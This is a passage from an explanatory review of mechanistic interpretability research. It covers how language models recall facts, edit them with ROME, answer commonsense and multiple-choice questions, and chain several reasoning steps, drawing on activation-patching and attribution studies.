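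Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the subject's did, even in prompts that mention the relation after the subject, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

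Geva and colleagues then looked at what the attention layers add at the last token. They counted a prompt as an extraction if the highest-scoring token in the attention output of at least one layer was the model's final answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts that met this criterion in GPT-2 XL.

| What the last token could attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2 |
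| Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4 |
| Everything except the relation | 31.5 |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2 |
| Only the first token | 0 |

The MLP blocks produced an extraction in 31.3% of prompts, less than half the figure for attention. By this measure, the third step happens mainly in the attention heads.

Some of those heads appear to store part of the model's knowledge as well as move information between words. Geva and colleagues multiplied out the weights that determine what each head copies, and listed the tokens that a head would promote if it attended to a given word. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten tokens that some head would promote for part of the subject's name. These pairings of subject and answer were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads contained hundreds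 of them. The calculation is approximate because it uses a word's original embedding, whereas a real head receives a vector that earlier layers have altered.

### Causal tracing

A year earlier, a different experiment had pointed to the MLP blocks in the middle layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the subject and then repairs one part of the model at a time. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle":

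1. Run the model normally and store its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the usual variation among embeddings, so the model tends to lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored vector at one token and one layer. Later layers compute from the restored vector as usual.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

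indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise with one vector restored) − P(Seattle, noise)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.60 to 0.10, and restoring the vector at layer 15 raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, half of the drop the noise caused.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from the last token's final vector. The early peak at the subject was a new finding. MLP outputs accounted for most of it, and restoring them recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

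Meng and colleagues also restored a vector at the subject while fixing the outputs of the MLP blocks there to their values from the noisy run. Restoring a vector from one of the lowest layers then had almost no effect, but restoring one from a higher layer still helped the model produce the answer. The low-layer vector identifies the subject, and the MLP blocks in between must process it before it helps to produce the answer.

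Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it can locate only the parts of the model that depend on the subject. Relation words such as "is in downtown" receive no noise, so activations that represent the relation alone barely change, and restoring them does not help recover the answer. Attention knockout can test the parts that causal tracing misses. The noisy embeddings are also unlike those of any real word, though Meng and colleagues got similar results with other kinds of noise.

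Meng and colleagues place facts in a range of middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues find that early layers contribute too and that attention heads also store some associations. The two studies disagree somewhat, partly because Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to follow a single answer, while Geva and colleagues counted all the words the model associates with the subject.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

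If a fact lies in one place, changing that place should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters the output weights of a single MLP block. Let k be the list of the block's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and let W be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. The block's output is Wk. To make the model answer "Paris", the researchers first search for an output v that would produce this answer, and then change W so that k gives v:

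new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The matrix C records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text, and it keeps the edit from affecting other subjects more than necessary. If C were the identity matrix, each neuron's output vector would shift in proportion to its activation on "Space Needle". ROME therefore changes many neurons slightly instead of rewriting one.

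On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after an edit with ROME, up from 22.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so getting the model to repeat a new fact is easy. Making the change carry over to other wordings without altering other facts is harder. Meng and colleagues report that ROME did this on a more difficult set of false statements, and that edits worked best at the locations identified by tracing.

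Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) challenged that last link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They tested whether edits to each fact worked better in the layers where tracing had found a larger effect. Edits that replaced one fact with another did not. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the tracing result added almost no information about whether the edit would succeed. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing was related to success in only one of these variants, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

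The flow of information in a transformer helps explain why an edit can work in a layer other than the one tracing identifies. Suppose the MLP block in layer 5 contributes 2 to the final logit for "Seattle", the one in layer 15 contributes 3, and later heads read the sum of the two at "Needle". Tracing points to layer 15. But an edit to layer 5 that adds 8 to the logit for "Paris" outweighs both contributions without removing either, because the heads read the total regardless of which layer supplied it.

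Meng and colleagues had proposed that the middle MLP layers are interchangeable, so that any of them could store any fact. If so, an edit should work in several layers, not only the one with the highest tracing score. This explanation defends causal tracing as a description of how the model recalls facts, but it weakens the case for ROME, because if an edit can succeed in a layer that did not store the fact, its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. Geva and colleagues took the mismatch between tracing scores and editing success as a reason to study how models retrieve facts as well as where they store them.

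### Several weak contributions

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a less orderly account than the three steps above, which resemble a lookup where the relation determines what the heads fetch. It describes several mechanisms that add to the logits independently, each of which may be too weak to produce the answer by itself. Some heads attend to the subject and promote things associated with it, even those irrelevant to the question. Others attend to the relation and promote answers of the right kind, whatever the subject. A third group draws on both, and the MLP blocks also contribute. The right answer gets the highest logit because all of these mechanisms promote it.

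The following table shows how this could work for "Beats Music is owned by". The numbers are invented.

| Contribution to the logit of | "Apple" | "Google" | "headphones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the subject | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Heads that attend to the relation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Heads that draw on both | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP blocks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

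The subject heads raise the logits of "Apple" and "headphones" equally, and the relation heads raise those of "Apple" and "Google" equally. Together they put "Apple" 3 logits ahead of both "headphones" and "Google", which makes it about 20 times as likely as either. Neurons combine in the same way to single out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68.

"Apple" also stays in first place if any one row is missing. Without the subject heads, for example, it still leads "Google" by 3.0 to 2.0. Ablating one group at a time would therefore suggest that none of them was needed. This problem arises even when there are no backup heads that become active after damage.

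The additive account fits one of the knockout results. When Geva and colleagues blocked all attention from the last token to the subject, an attention layer still promoted the right answer in 30.2% of prompts. In some of those prompts, the relation alone may have suggested the answer, as "played the" suggests "guitar". Alternatively, information about the subject may already have reached the tokens after it, which the knockout experiment cannot rule out.

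### From knowledge neurons to many neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) presented the strongest version of the idea that facts are stored in specific places in a model. They worked with BERT, which fills in a missing word, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is [blank]". They scored each neuron in the MLP blocks with integrated gradients, which EAP-IG later adapted for edges, raising the neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which removes neurons that respond to a particular phrase.

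This selection left a handful of neurons per fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. These tests show that the neurons affect the answer, but not that they contain the fact. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" whenever the prompt mentions Ireland would also be selected, although it would be just as active for a question about the country's largest city.

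More recent evidence from a larger model suggests that recalling a fact involves more neurons than this. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to make a model get facts wrong, and found that they usually had to change many. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model reaches the answer through several interpretable paths. Shone and Dunlap judged each neuron by what it contributes to the output as well as by what makes it fire, and also found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

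Knowing what makes a neuron fire is not enough to understand what it does. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, but only when its activation is negative. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John".

That neuron also shows how a fact can be readable without having a place of its own. It represents the name "John", which is part of many facts. The knowledge that John wrote the fourth Gospel lies in whatever connects "fourth Gospel" to this neuron and others like it. Switching the neuron off would weaken every answer that begins with "John", while other paths might still produce the answer about the Gospel. Someone who wants to remove a single fact can therefore identify the relevant neurons, but many of them are likely to serve other facts too.

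### The same fact in different languages

If neurons represent concepts rather than particular sentences, the same neurons should be active when a question is asked in another language. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that many of them are. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require combining two facts, such as naming the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answers "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

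The researchers used attribution patching to find the neurons and heads that most affect the answer, then traced back to the components that feed into them. They also traced why a head attends to a given token, which attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns cannot show. Across 100 questions, the important neurons included a large group shared between languages and smaller groups specific to one language. Neuron 1787 in layer 21 promotes "USA" and its Chinese equivalents, and neuron 1938 in layer 24 promotes "Washington" in both English and Chinese. 70% of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

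Sun and colleagues checked the selection by ablation. Removing the top 50 neurons or the top 40 heads brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random ones had little effect. They also ablated the model and restored only neurons in the circuit. Restoring 500 of them, well under 1% of the total, brought accuracy back to more than 60%. This second result is less striking than it looks, because the restored neurons include late ones that promote the answer directly, and their activations already contain much of the result of recall.

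According to the study, the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it in some languages. The same head that attends to information about America for the English question attends to information about Canada for the Italian one. Amplifying the "America" neurons and suppressing the "Canada" neurons changed the Italian answer to "Washington". Activating neurons specific to Chinese and suppressing those specific to Italian made the model answer an Italian question correctly in Chinese.

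These interventions show that the model can get from "America" to "Washington" in Italian, and that different neurons control the language of the answer. They do not show that the model could recall in Italian that Faris is American, which is the fact it got wrong, because the researchers supplied "America" themselves.

Sun and colleagues tried to repair the model by fine-tuning only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy in Japanese rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the average over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. But fine-tuning 100 of the least important heads also raised the average, to 17.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. Localisation still helped somewhat, which is a better result than Hase and colleagues found for editing single facts.

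### Differences between model families

The roles of MLP blocks and attention heads in factual recall may differ between transformers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families by intervening on attention and MLP modules separately. It confirmed that early MLP blocks are important for recall in GPT-type models, but found that recall in Qwen-type models depended more on attention than on the MLP blocks.

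Sun and colleagues' results from a Qwen model do not contradict this, but they show that MLP neurons are still necessary in that model. The neurons they found were concentrated in the deeper layers and often promoted the answer itself or a closely related word, whereas the blocks in the GPT account act early, at the subject. The search method may explain some of this difference. Sun and colleagues started from the answer's logit and worked backwards, which favours parts close to the output. They also used attribution patching, which Zhang and Wang found much less accurate for factual recall than for the other tasks they tested.

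### How recall differs from addition

Researchers have traced both arithmetic and factual recall in GPT-J, among other models, so the differences between the two are not simply differences between models. For both kinds of prompt, the model first processes the important words, attention heads then move information to the last token, and the answer builds up there. The main difference is where the MLP blocks contribute most.

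| | Sum | Fact, in GPT-type models |
|---|---|---|
| At the numbers or the subject | MLP blocks represent each number's size and digits | MLP blocks add many associations |
| What heads bring to the last token | The two numbers | The relation, then often the answer itself |
| MLP blocks at the last token | Combine the numbers and promote the answer | Promote the answer less often than attention does |

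The order follows from what each answer depends on. A model can start gathering facts about Beats Music as soon as it has read the name, since "Apple" is associated with the company whatever the question is. In "27 + 35 =", 27 alone doesn't make 62 a more likely answer than other numbers. The model has to bring the two numbers together first, so the MLP blocks after the transfer compute the sum.

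The contrast is weaker for sums that a model has memorised and for steps that resemble recall, such as the last-digit lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

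## Which parts answer a commonsense question?

Researchers know much less about how models answer commonsense questions than about how they add numbers or recall facts. They have found some groups of heads and a few MLP blocks that matter in particular models, but there is no agreed account of how a model gets from question to answer. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. Commonsense reasoning may also be too broad a category, since Han and colleagues found that physical and social questions rely on largely separate neurons.

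### Why commonsense is hard to trace

Activation patching works best on a prompt with one short right answer, paired with a nearly identical prompt that has a different answer. "27 + 35 =" is ideal, but many commonsense prompts have several right answers. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "People eat", which can continue with "rice", "meat" or "bread". The model's top choice is therefore weak evidence of whether it knows what people can eat. Other commonsense questions need a sentence or two of explanation, which spreads the reasoning over many tokens.

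It is also hard to write a matching corrupted prompt. One of the pairs that Han and colleagues used contrasts sunlight on a calm lake with sunlight on ploughed earth. A version for activation patching might be:

- Clean: "Sunlight falls on a calm lake. The surface mostly", with the answer "reflects".
- Corrupted: "Sunlight falls on a ploughed field. The surface mostly", with the answer "absorbs".

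The two prompts have the same number of words, but "ploughed" may take more than one token, which would misalign the later positions. The model may also give its highest logit to a third word, such as "glitters", so the researcher has to compare only the logits of "reflects" and "absorbs". The right answer is also open to dispute, because a lake absorbs most of the light that reaches it when the sun is high, and "reflects" describes the glare that people notice.

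A more serious problem is that the pair changes too much. Changing 86 + 15 to 86 + 16 alters one number, whereas changing a lake to a field alters everything the model associates with the place. Patching filters out differences that don't affect the answer, but it will pick out a head that merely links "lake" with "reflects", along with any head that helps work out how a smooth surface reflects light. A third prompt about a calm pond would help, because it changes the wording but not the answer.

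A short program can generate thousands of addition pairs, but each commonsense pair needs its own wording. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about open-ended mathematics, where one template is unlikely to fit even two problems from the same benchmark.

### Plausibility judgements in GPT-2

To avoid the problem of multiple right answers, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-2 judge whether statements such as "A man swallows a paintball" were true or false. They then used causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues had done for facts, but added noise to the subject, verb and object in turn.

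Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL was right 51.3% of the time on one of the two datasets, which is close to guessing, and tracing showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning on the task, it was right 77.1% of the time, and tracing showed that the last tokens of the subject, verb and object all mattered. The effect peaked in layer 5 of the model's 48 layers for the subject and verb, and in layer 12 for the object. For encyclopaedic facts, Meng and colleagues had found the peak in layer 15, at the subject. Gupta and colleagues concluded that judging plausibility depends on earlier MLP blocks than recalling facts does, and on every part of the sentence.

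The pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, so it may partly describe a true-or-false classifier that the extra training created. But tracing a model that cannot do the task would not have been informative, because there would be no right answer for the restored activations to recover.

Gupta and colleagues also edited the weights of the MLP blocks to correct the model's mistakes, and tested whether each correction carried over to related statements. For example, if the model learns that a tree cannot kick a ball, it should also accept that trees have no legs and that kicking a ball requires legs. On the first dataset, edits at the verb corrected 87.9% of the mistakes in this test, but accuracy on the supporting statements stayed at 31.1%, and accuracy on paraphrases rose only from 33.6% to 37.4%. The edits also changed the model's answers to about 42% of the related statements they should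 not have affected. Edits at the object worked better on the second dataset, where accuracy on paraphrases rose from 33.7% to 47.9%, but accuracy on supporting statements still rose by less than 3 points. The edits mostly changed whether the model accepted a sentence, and had much less effect on the knowledge that would justify its answer.

### Tracing back from the answer

Newer models can explain their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers more to trace. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including StrategyQA and SocialIQA. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. SocialIQA is a multiple-choice test like CommonsenseQA, but its questions are about people's feelings and motives.

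One StrategyQA question is whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines. Gemma replies that Harry Potter is a fictional character, that fictional characters cannot book flights, and that the answer is therefore no. The researchers started from "no" and worked backwards:

1. Use activation patching to find the five heads with the largest direct effect on the token.
2. Find the two earlier tokens that receive the most attention from these heads.
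3. Repeat the process from those tokens until the trail reaches the question.

GPT-4 wrote the corrupted prompts, changing three or four words at a time. For a SocialIQA question about someone called Kendall, it replaced "what came out shocked everyone" with "what came out was softer than expected". This changed Gemma's description of Kendall from "aggressive" to "quiet". When human judges compared GPT-4's prompts with ones written by graduate students, they rated 80% of the pairs as ties and preferred GPT-4's prompt in 8% and the student's in 12%.

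Wang and colleagues measured effects by dividing the probability of the predicted token by the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. A head that raises the probabilities of "fictional", "wizard" and "British" equally therefore has little measured effect on "fictional". They also applied the logit lens to the outputs of heads and MLP blocks. The table shows the three stages they describe for Gemma on StrategyQA.

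| Stage | Position | Attention heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment and broadcast | "Harry Potter", then the end of the question | Heads in layers 29 and 39 promote related words such as "wizard" | Blocks in layers 7 and 32 add associations |
| Retrieval and reranking | Just before "fictional" | Heads in layers 25 and 29 retrieve several associations | The block in layer 37 strongly favours "fictional" |
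| Conclusion | "Thus", "cannot", then the answer | Heads in layer 25 collect information at "Thus", and attention in layer 34 favours "no" | Blocks in layers 37 and 38 strengthen "no" |

The first stage resembles the enrichment of the subject that Geva and colleagues found in factual recall. The second stage does more than it does in factual recall, because different questions about the same subject can require different facts. A model needs the fact that Ganesha is a Hindu god to answer whether he is associated with Thor, and the fact that he has an elephant's head to answer whether he looks like a tiger. According to Wang and colleagues, the attention heads bring in several candidate facts, and the later MLP blocks rank the relevant one first.

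Knocking out the top ten heads for either the retrieved association ("fictional") or the final answer ("no") reduced that token's probability by 30–60%, compared with at most 2% for ten random heads. Some drop from knocking out the top heads was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen them for their direct effect on the same token. Knocking out the reranking MLP block reduced the probability of the association by 42% in Gemma (layer 37) and 52% in Llama 2 (layer 20), but the researchers compared only the heads with random parts.

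The backward trail is weaker evidence than the knockouts. It selects earlier tokens by attention weight, which can be high even when a head copies very little, and it drops all but the strongest connections. Getting to the final answer is also easy once the model has written "cannot". For the harder step, from "fictional character" to "cannot", the study shows where information about the conclusion collects but not how the model reaches it.

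Gemma's mistakes fit the account of retrieval and reranking. In 74% of its 167 failures on StrategyQA training questions, it used a wrong or irrelevant fact. For example, it described Persephone as the goddess of the underworld when a question about landscape gardening depended on her link with vegetation. The right word was typically among its top five predictions. The researchers corrected 93% of these retrieval failures by adding a feature direction for the right association to the residual stream. However, they had identified that association from the dataset's explanations, so the experiment shows that the later steps work when researchers supply the right fact.

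Fine-tuning only 32 heads and one MLP block raised Gemma's accuracy on StrategyQA from 70.7% to 80.3%, slightly above the 79.0% from fine-tuning the whole model. On WinoGrande, a commonsense test not used in training, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 60.3%. In Llama 2, the same method improved the WinoGrande score but lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.3% to 64.1%. The study did not test fine-tuning 32 other heads for comparison, and when Sun and colleagues ran such a test in their work on Japanese, the other heads produced most of the gain.

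On CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, enrichment of the subject was much weaker, and the important heads attended instead to the listed options, which already included the answer. Only StrategyQA therefore showed all three stages clearly. Its questions often depend on encyclopaedic facts, so the resemblance to factual recall may come partly from the choice of questions.

### Picking the letter

In a multiple-choice test, a model has to choose an option and produce its letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues studied how three models produce the letter (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024). They used HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They also wrote a task that needs no knowledge, in which the model reads that corn is yellow and then has to choose corn's colour from four lettered options.

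In the activation patching experiments, the right option moved from A to B and everything else stayed the same. Olmo 7B Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, relied mainly on attention in layer 24 to produce the new letter on both HellaSwag and the colour task. On HellaSwag, a single head accounted for that layer's effect. Heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then raised the right letter's score above the others, while MLP blocks raised the scores of all four letters about equally. In the Llama and Qwen models, the important layers were also largely the same across tasks.

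If a researcher tested a circuit with these heads only on HellaSwag, it could look like a commonsense circuit, but the same heads also help to copy a colour. The experiment was designed to find them, since the right option was the same in both prompts and only its letter differed. In ordinary commonsense pairs, the reasoning and the letter both change, so patching finds the parts for both. For example, if the lake question has the options "A. reflects" and "B. absorbs", changing the lake to a field changes the letter of the right answer as well as the reasoning.

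*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separates the two steps more clearly. The researchers trained probes on school science questions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the middle layers, a probe could read the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option. When the researchers shuffled the letters without moving the options, this probe still found the right position but no longer the right letter. Probes could read the letter only later, close to where the model had to produce it.

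Patching supports part of this account. Copying the full vectors at the ends of the relevant options carried over most of the answer, with a faithfulness of at least 0.70 in seven of eight comparisons. Copying only the directions that the probe used after the last option had almost no effect until the final token before the answer. The model therefore uses information stored at the options, but the early signal that the probe detected does not directly control the answer letter.

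The two steps may also use different heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend mainly to the text of an option. Earlier researchers found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, that attend to the option's label. Commonsense is more likely to influence the decision heads. Researchers can check for letter heads by running the same options on a copying task, or mostly avoid the problem by having the model answer in words.

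### Different sets of heads can do the job

Nam and colleagues study CommonsenseQA without corrupted prompts. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and train the gates to keep the right answers likely. They do this twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high despite the pressure towards 0, and interferes if its gate drops despite the pressure towards 1. If the gate moves with the pressure both times, the model does not need that head for the task.

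The researchers repeated this ten times from different random starts. The table gives the percentage of heads that helped in all ten runs.

| Model | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.9 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.5 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 25.3 |

Many more heads, between 57% and 75%, helped with commonsense in at least one run. Different small sets of heads can therefore be enough to answer the questions, and chance partly determines which set a search finds. A circuit from a single search on CommonsenseQA may be sufficient, but other circuits may be too, and the intact model may mainly use one of those. The mathematics problems needed several steps, so the gap between the columns may reflect the number of steps as much as the type of reasoning. The commonsense figures also include any heads that process the multiple-choice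 format.

### Abstract relations or familiar content?

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested everyday physical, spatial and causal reasoning using problems answered in words. In one problem, soup is on a table when someone turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The right answer is "colder", but people and models often choose "warmer". Small changes in content greatly affected accuracy. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

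To find the heads behind such answers, the researchers wrote six variants of each problem, 2,730 pairs in all. Three variants changed a relation that affects the answer, such as replacing "The painting is North of Ali" with "The painting is South of Ali". The other three changed something that should not matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain, a control missing from the lake and field example. The researchers then patched each head's activation from every variant into the original problem. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if it affected the answer mainly when the relation changed, and content-sensitive if it did so mainly when the irrelevant detail changed.

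Gemma 4 12B had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads, and the content-sensitive ones tended to be in earlier layers. Removing the most content-sensitive heads, by setting them to zero, made the model's answers less like people's and had a larger effect than removing random heads. Removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads had a smaller effect than removing random ones. The pattern held across 15 models, and removing content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models answer such questions largely by matching familiar patterns.

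The layers the heads are in may also explain the result. Damage to an early head can spread through more layers, and the random heads came from the whole model, not from the same layers. A head that carries the word "soup" to later positions would also count as content-sensitive, and any method of reasoning about soup would need it.

The result also comes from a model that often gets these questions wrong. Given two options, Gemma 4 12B was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people and 87% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's answers were less like people's than Gemma's were, and because its weights are not public, the researchers could not test whether it relies on the same kinds of heads.

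## What happens when a problem needs several steps?

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. To solve a word problem, it has to choose an operation before doing any arithmetic. A model that answers immediately has to do all the steps in one pass through its layers, and researchers have mostly found the earlier steps in earlier layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread the steps over many passes, but most circuit methods explain only one pass at a time.

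### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas sentence with "Austin". It could work out the state first, or it could simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out which. They sorted the active features by hand into groups with related meanings, and the main path through the graph had three parts:

1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
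2. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features.

The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips Texas, so the model uses both routes.

The researchers tested the graph on the real model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

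The most convincing test swaps the middle concept. The researchers took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated these features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt suggests Sacramento, so the last step must use the state as its input. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activation.

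The swap shows that the two-step route can control the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the logit for "Austin" normally comes from that route. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas prompt is one of those successes.

### When the second fact comes too late

Models often recall two facts separately but fail to combine them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied this failure in six Llama and Pythia models, with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The researchers dropped any prompt that the model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer", since a correct answer might be a guess.

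They used Patchscopes to find the layer where each name first appeared. This method copies a vector into another prompt, where the model generates a description of it in words. The table shows how often each name was readable in Llama 3 8B, and the average layer (of 32) where it first appeared. The failures include only prompts where the model could recall each fact separately.

| | Correct answers | Failures |
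|---|---|---|
| "John Lennon" at the song title | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| "Yoko Ono" at the last token | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues suggest that the model resolves the first fact too late. Early MLP blocks supply many of the facts associated with a name, as in ordinary factual recall. By the time information about Lennon reaches the last token, those blocks have already run, and later layers may not store who his wife was. However, the intermediate name appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models.

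To test the explanation, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue. This back-patching gives the model extra layers to finish the computation. It corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. Some of these successes may be luck, because the researchers counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs.

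A later study of a trained model, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), also found that the two steps happen in order, with the transition at layer 5. Longer chains fit this order less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J and Llama 3 8B questions that link up to four facts. When Llama answered two-fact questions correctly, the middle name was first readable at the subject around layer 4.6, and the answer at the last token around layer 10.1. For four-fact questions, the answer appeared around layer 4.2, before the first middle name at around layer 5.6, so the model cannot have derived the answer from that name.

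Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many likely answers early, guided by the wording, and that later attention layers select one. For example, a question that ends by asking for a country's official language could make "English" likely before the model has identified the country. Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, and an answer it finds there may not affect the output, so the researchers also damaged early activations. In GPT-J, damage at the last tokens did more harm than damage at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the last tokens did much less harm, so the early guess seems to matter mainly in GPT-J, the weaker model.

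Combining two facts without writing anything down is also hard to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability only began to appear in its largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even in those runs, accuracy fell most of the way to chance when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Frontier models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 may do considerably better.

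### Choosing the operation before calculating

In a word problem, the two steps are of different kinds. The model has to work out from a story that it should add, and then do the addition. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, argue that models do these in sequence, which they call abstract-then-compute. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.)

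The researchers separated the steps with two kinds of prompt pairs. One kind changes only the operation, by swapping a verb (someone with 5 apples either "buys" or "eats" 3), and the other changes only the numbers. They then patched activations at the prompt's last token in Llama 3 8B. Patching began to restore the operation around layer 13. The numbers arrived through attention in layers 15 and 16, the same layers where Nikankin and colleagues found the heads that carry the two numbers in plain sums. The MLP effect peaked at layer 18, where the calculation seems to begin.

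A further experiment transferred the operation without the numbers. The researchers took vectors from a problem that requires 5 + 3 and patched them into one that requires 11 − 7. With vectors from layers 13 and 14, the probability of "18" rose, which is the answer the model should get if it applies the copied addition to its own 11 and 7. From layer 15 on, the patch also carried over the numbers, so the probability of "18" fell and that of "8" rose.

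Cheng and colleagues could also transfer the operation from a problem without numbers. When they patched vectors from a story with the answer x − y into a 5 + 3 problem, the model favoured 2. This worked equally well when the two stories were unrelated, so the model's representation of subtraction does not depend on a particular story. The researchers analysed whole attention and MLP layers and did not identify individual heads.

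### Heads that plan the operations

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) extends the account to longer school problems and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It divides the process into four stages: the model strips away story details (ending at layer 22), plans the operations (layer 36), fills in the numbers (layer 40) and calculates (layer 80). A probe at the position just before the answer could detect names and objects from the story with 78% accuracy until layer 22, where accuracy fell to about chance. It could detect the numbers only from layer 40.

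Qu and Gomes could not identify the planning stage with a probe, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms. Instead, they patched activations between problems that were alike except that one needed an extra operation. Replacing the activations of the whole question had its full effect before layer 22, but only 21% of that effect remained by layer 36. By then, the model had extracted its plan from the question.

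They then examined why an irrelevant sentence in a problem can lead the model to a wrong answer. Replacing the question's activations with those from a version with a harmless filler sentence completely restored the right answer up to layer 22 but had almost no effect by layer 36, so the distraction corrupts the plan. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that errors on altered problems may come mostly from arithmetic, because models were much better at writing the right expression than at calculating its value. The newer result is better evidence about what causes errors when a problem contains an irrelevant sentence, because it locates the fault inside the model.

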